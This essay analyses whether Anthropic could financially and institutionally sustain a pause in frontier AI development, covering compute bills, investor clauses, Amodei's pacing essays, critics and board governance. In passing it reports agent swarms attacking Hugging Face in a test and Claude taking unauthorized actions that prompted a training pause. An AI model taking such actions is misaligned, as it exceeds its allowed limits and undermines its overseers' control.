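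Anthropic was in a weaker position in the third quarter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks people disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half. That was far slower than before, partly because the company was short of computing capacity. So a delay of a few months probably slows Anthropic's growth without reducing its existing revenue. Neither episode shows what would happen after a year of delay.

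How far a delay sets a company back also depends on how fast its rivals are moving. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent August to October inside Anthropic and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If rivals have sped up as much, a company that stops for six weeks now falls as far behind as it once would have in three months.

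If every leading company paused together, however, customers would have no better alternative, so the argument about fixed bills applies mainly to Anthropic pausing alone. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to ask for rules that bind its competitors.

### Clauses that reward growth

Some of Anthropic's funding depends directly on growth. Google can delay payment on its remaining convertible notes if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends partly on how much computing capacity arrives.

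Google's targets are based on revenue over the previous 12 months, which makes them less sensitive to a short pause. Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion. If quarterly revenue then stopped growing, the 12-month figure would still reach about $68 billion a year later, because the smaller quarters would drop out of the total. The targets are blacked out, so it is unknown whether $68 billion would meet them.

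The amounts are also small compared with Anthropic's reserves. If Anthropic failed Google's test, it would lose access to at most about $10 billion. Broadcom's notes carry higher interest if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, but even if it had issued all $42 billion at the higher rate, the extra interest would be about $1.7 billion in the first year.

These clauses would matter more after a long pause. After a year or two of weak revenue, Anthropic would be most in need of outside money and most likely to miss the targets. The clauses are a poor reason to rush out a model this quarter, but they make a pause of several years harder to finance.

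### What Anthropic has promised

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. He feared a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage.

Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training", and that developers would not lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown.

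He made a broader pledge at the listing on 19 November. According to Hindustan Times, he said Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure. He argued that the money from the listing strengthened this resolve. The cash estimates support this argument when applied to pauses lasting months, but investors bought the shares because they expected fast growth.

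Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

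According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" and cost it revenue. A prospectus statement is better evidence of a real delay than an essay is.

Anthropic had also paused some training and cybersecurity tests earlier in the year, after its agents took unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The Google minimum was already in force. Six weeks of committed payments come to about $8 billion, but Anthropic could use most of the computers for other work, and it kept selling its existing products. So fixed bills have not stopped Anthropic from pausing briefly.

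### Whether a cautious company has to stay in front

Amodei has another reason for not stopping, unrelated to compute bills. He thinks Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices because those practices attract staff and customers. For example, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it.

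If Amodei is right, a company with weak models would have less influence, because fewer people would want to work for it or buy from it. The compute contracts would then be partly a way to maintain that influence. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up, and that a company that is behind can still influence others, though less strongly.

That admission weakens the case against pausing. If Anthropic would keep much of its influence in second place, it could accept falling a few months behind for safety's sake. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also objects that a leading Anthropic pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI faster, which may do more harm than its safety practices do good.

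Amodei considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are large, and he believes it can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Anthropic would recognize that moment and act on it. A company whose revenue depends on continuing might well demand strong proof before stopping.

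### What the critics say

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if adequate safety measures were not in place. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited the change when it published a statement against Anthropic on 18 November, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The signers included the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

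The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". One signer, the physicist Max Tegmark, said the company boasts to investors that such AI is its competitive advantage, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The prospectus gives this some support, since it describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

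Mowshowitz reads the prospectus similarly. He concludes that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from admitting evaluators, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The six-week delay and the 14-day rule became public or took effect after he could have assessed the full November plan, but he was still doubtful in December.

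Anthropic dropped the commitment in February and signed the Google contract in March, which suggests that the Google bills weren't the main reason for the change. Talks were probably under way by February, and Anthropic had already ordered up to a million TPUs, so the expected bills may have had some influence. But competition alone could explain the decision. If so, looser contracts would make a pause cheaper without making Anthropic much more willing to take one.

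Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a pause is real. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay. Evaluators inside the company could confirm such dates, but Mowshowitz says their access has fallen short of what Anthropic promised.

### Who could insist on a pause

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for Anthropic to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that rivals create much of the risk anyway. Sharma calls these substantive safeguards but asks how well they would work if a delay meant missing a revenue target.

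Outside shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to release a model, because the trust elects most of the directors and the founders control the vote for the rest. But all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve the trust, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said the founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests.

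Anthropic's founders and employees would have a personal reason to oppose a long pause. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and employees together held an estimated $232 billion of shares and other equity. If a long pause cut the share price by a third, the employees would lose about $77 billion on paper, even if Anthropic could still pay Google.
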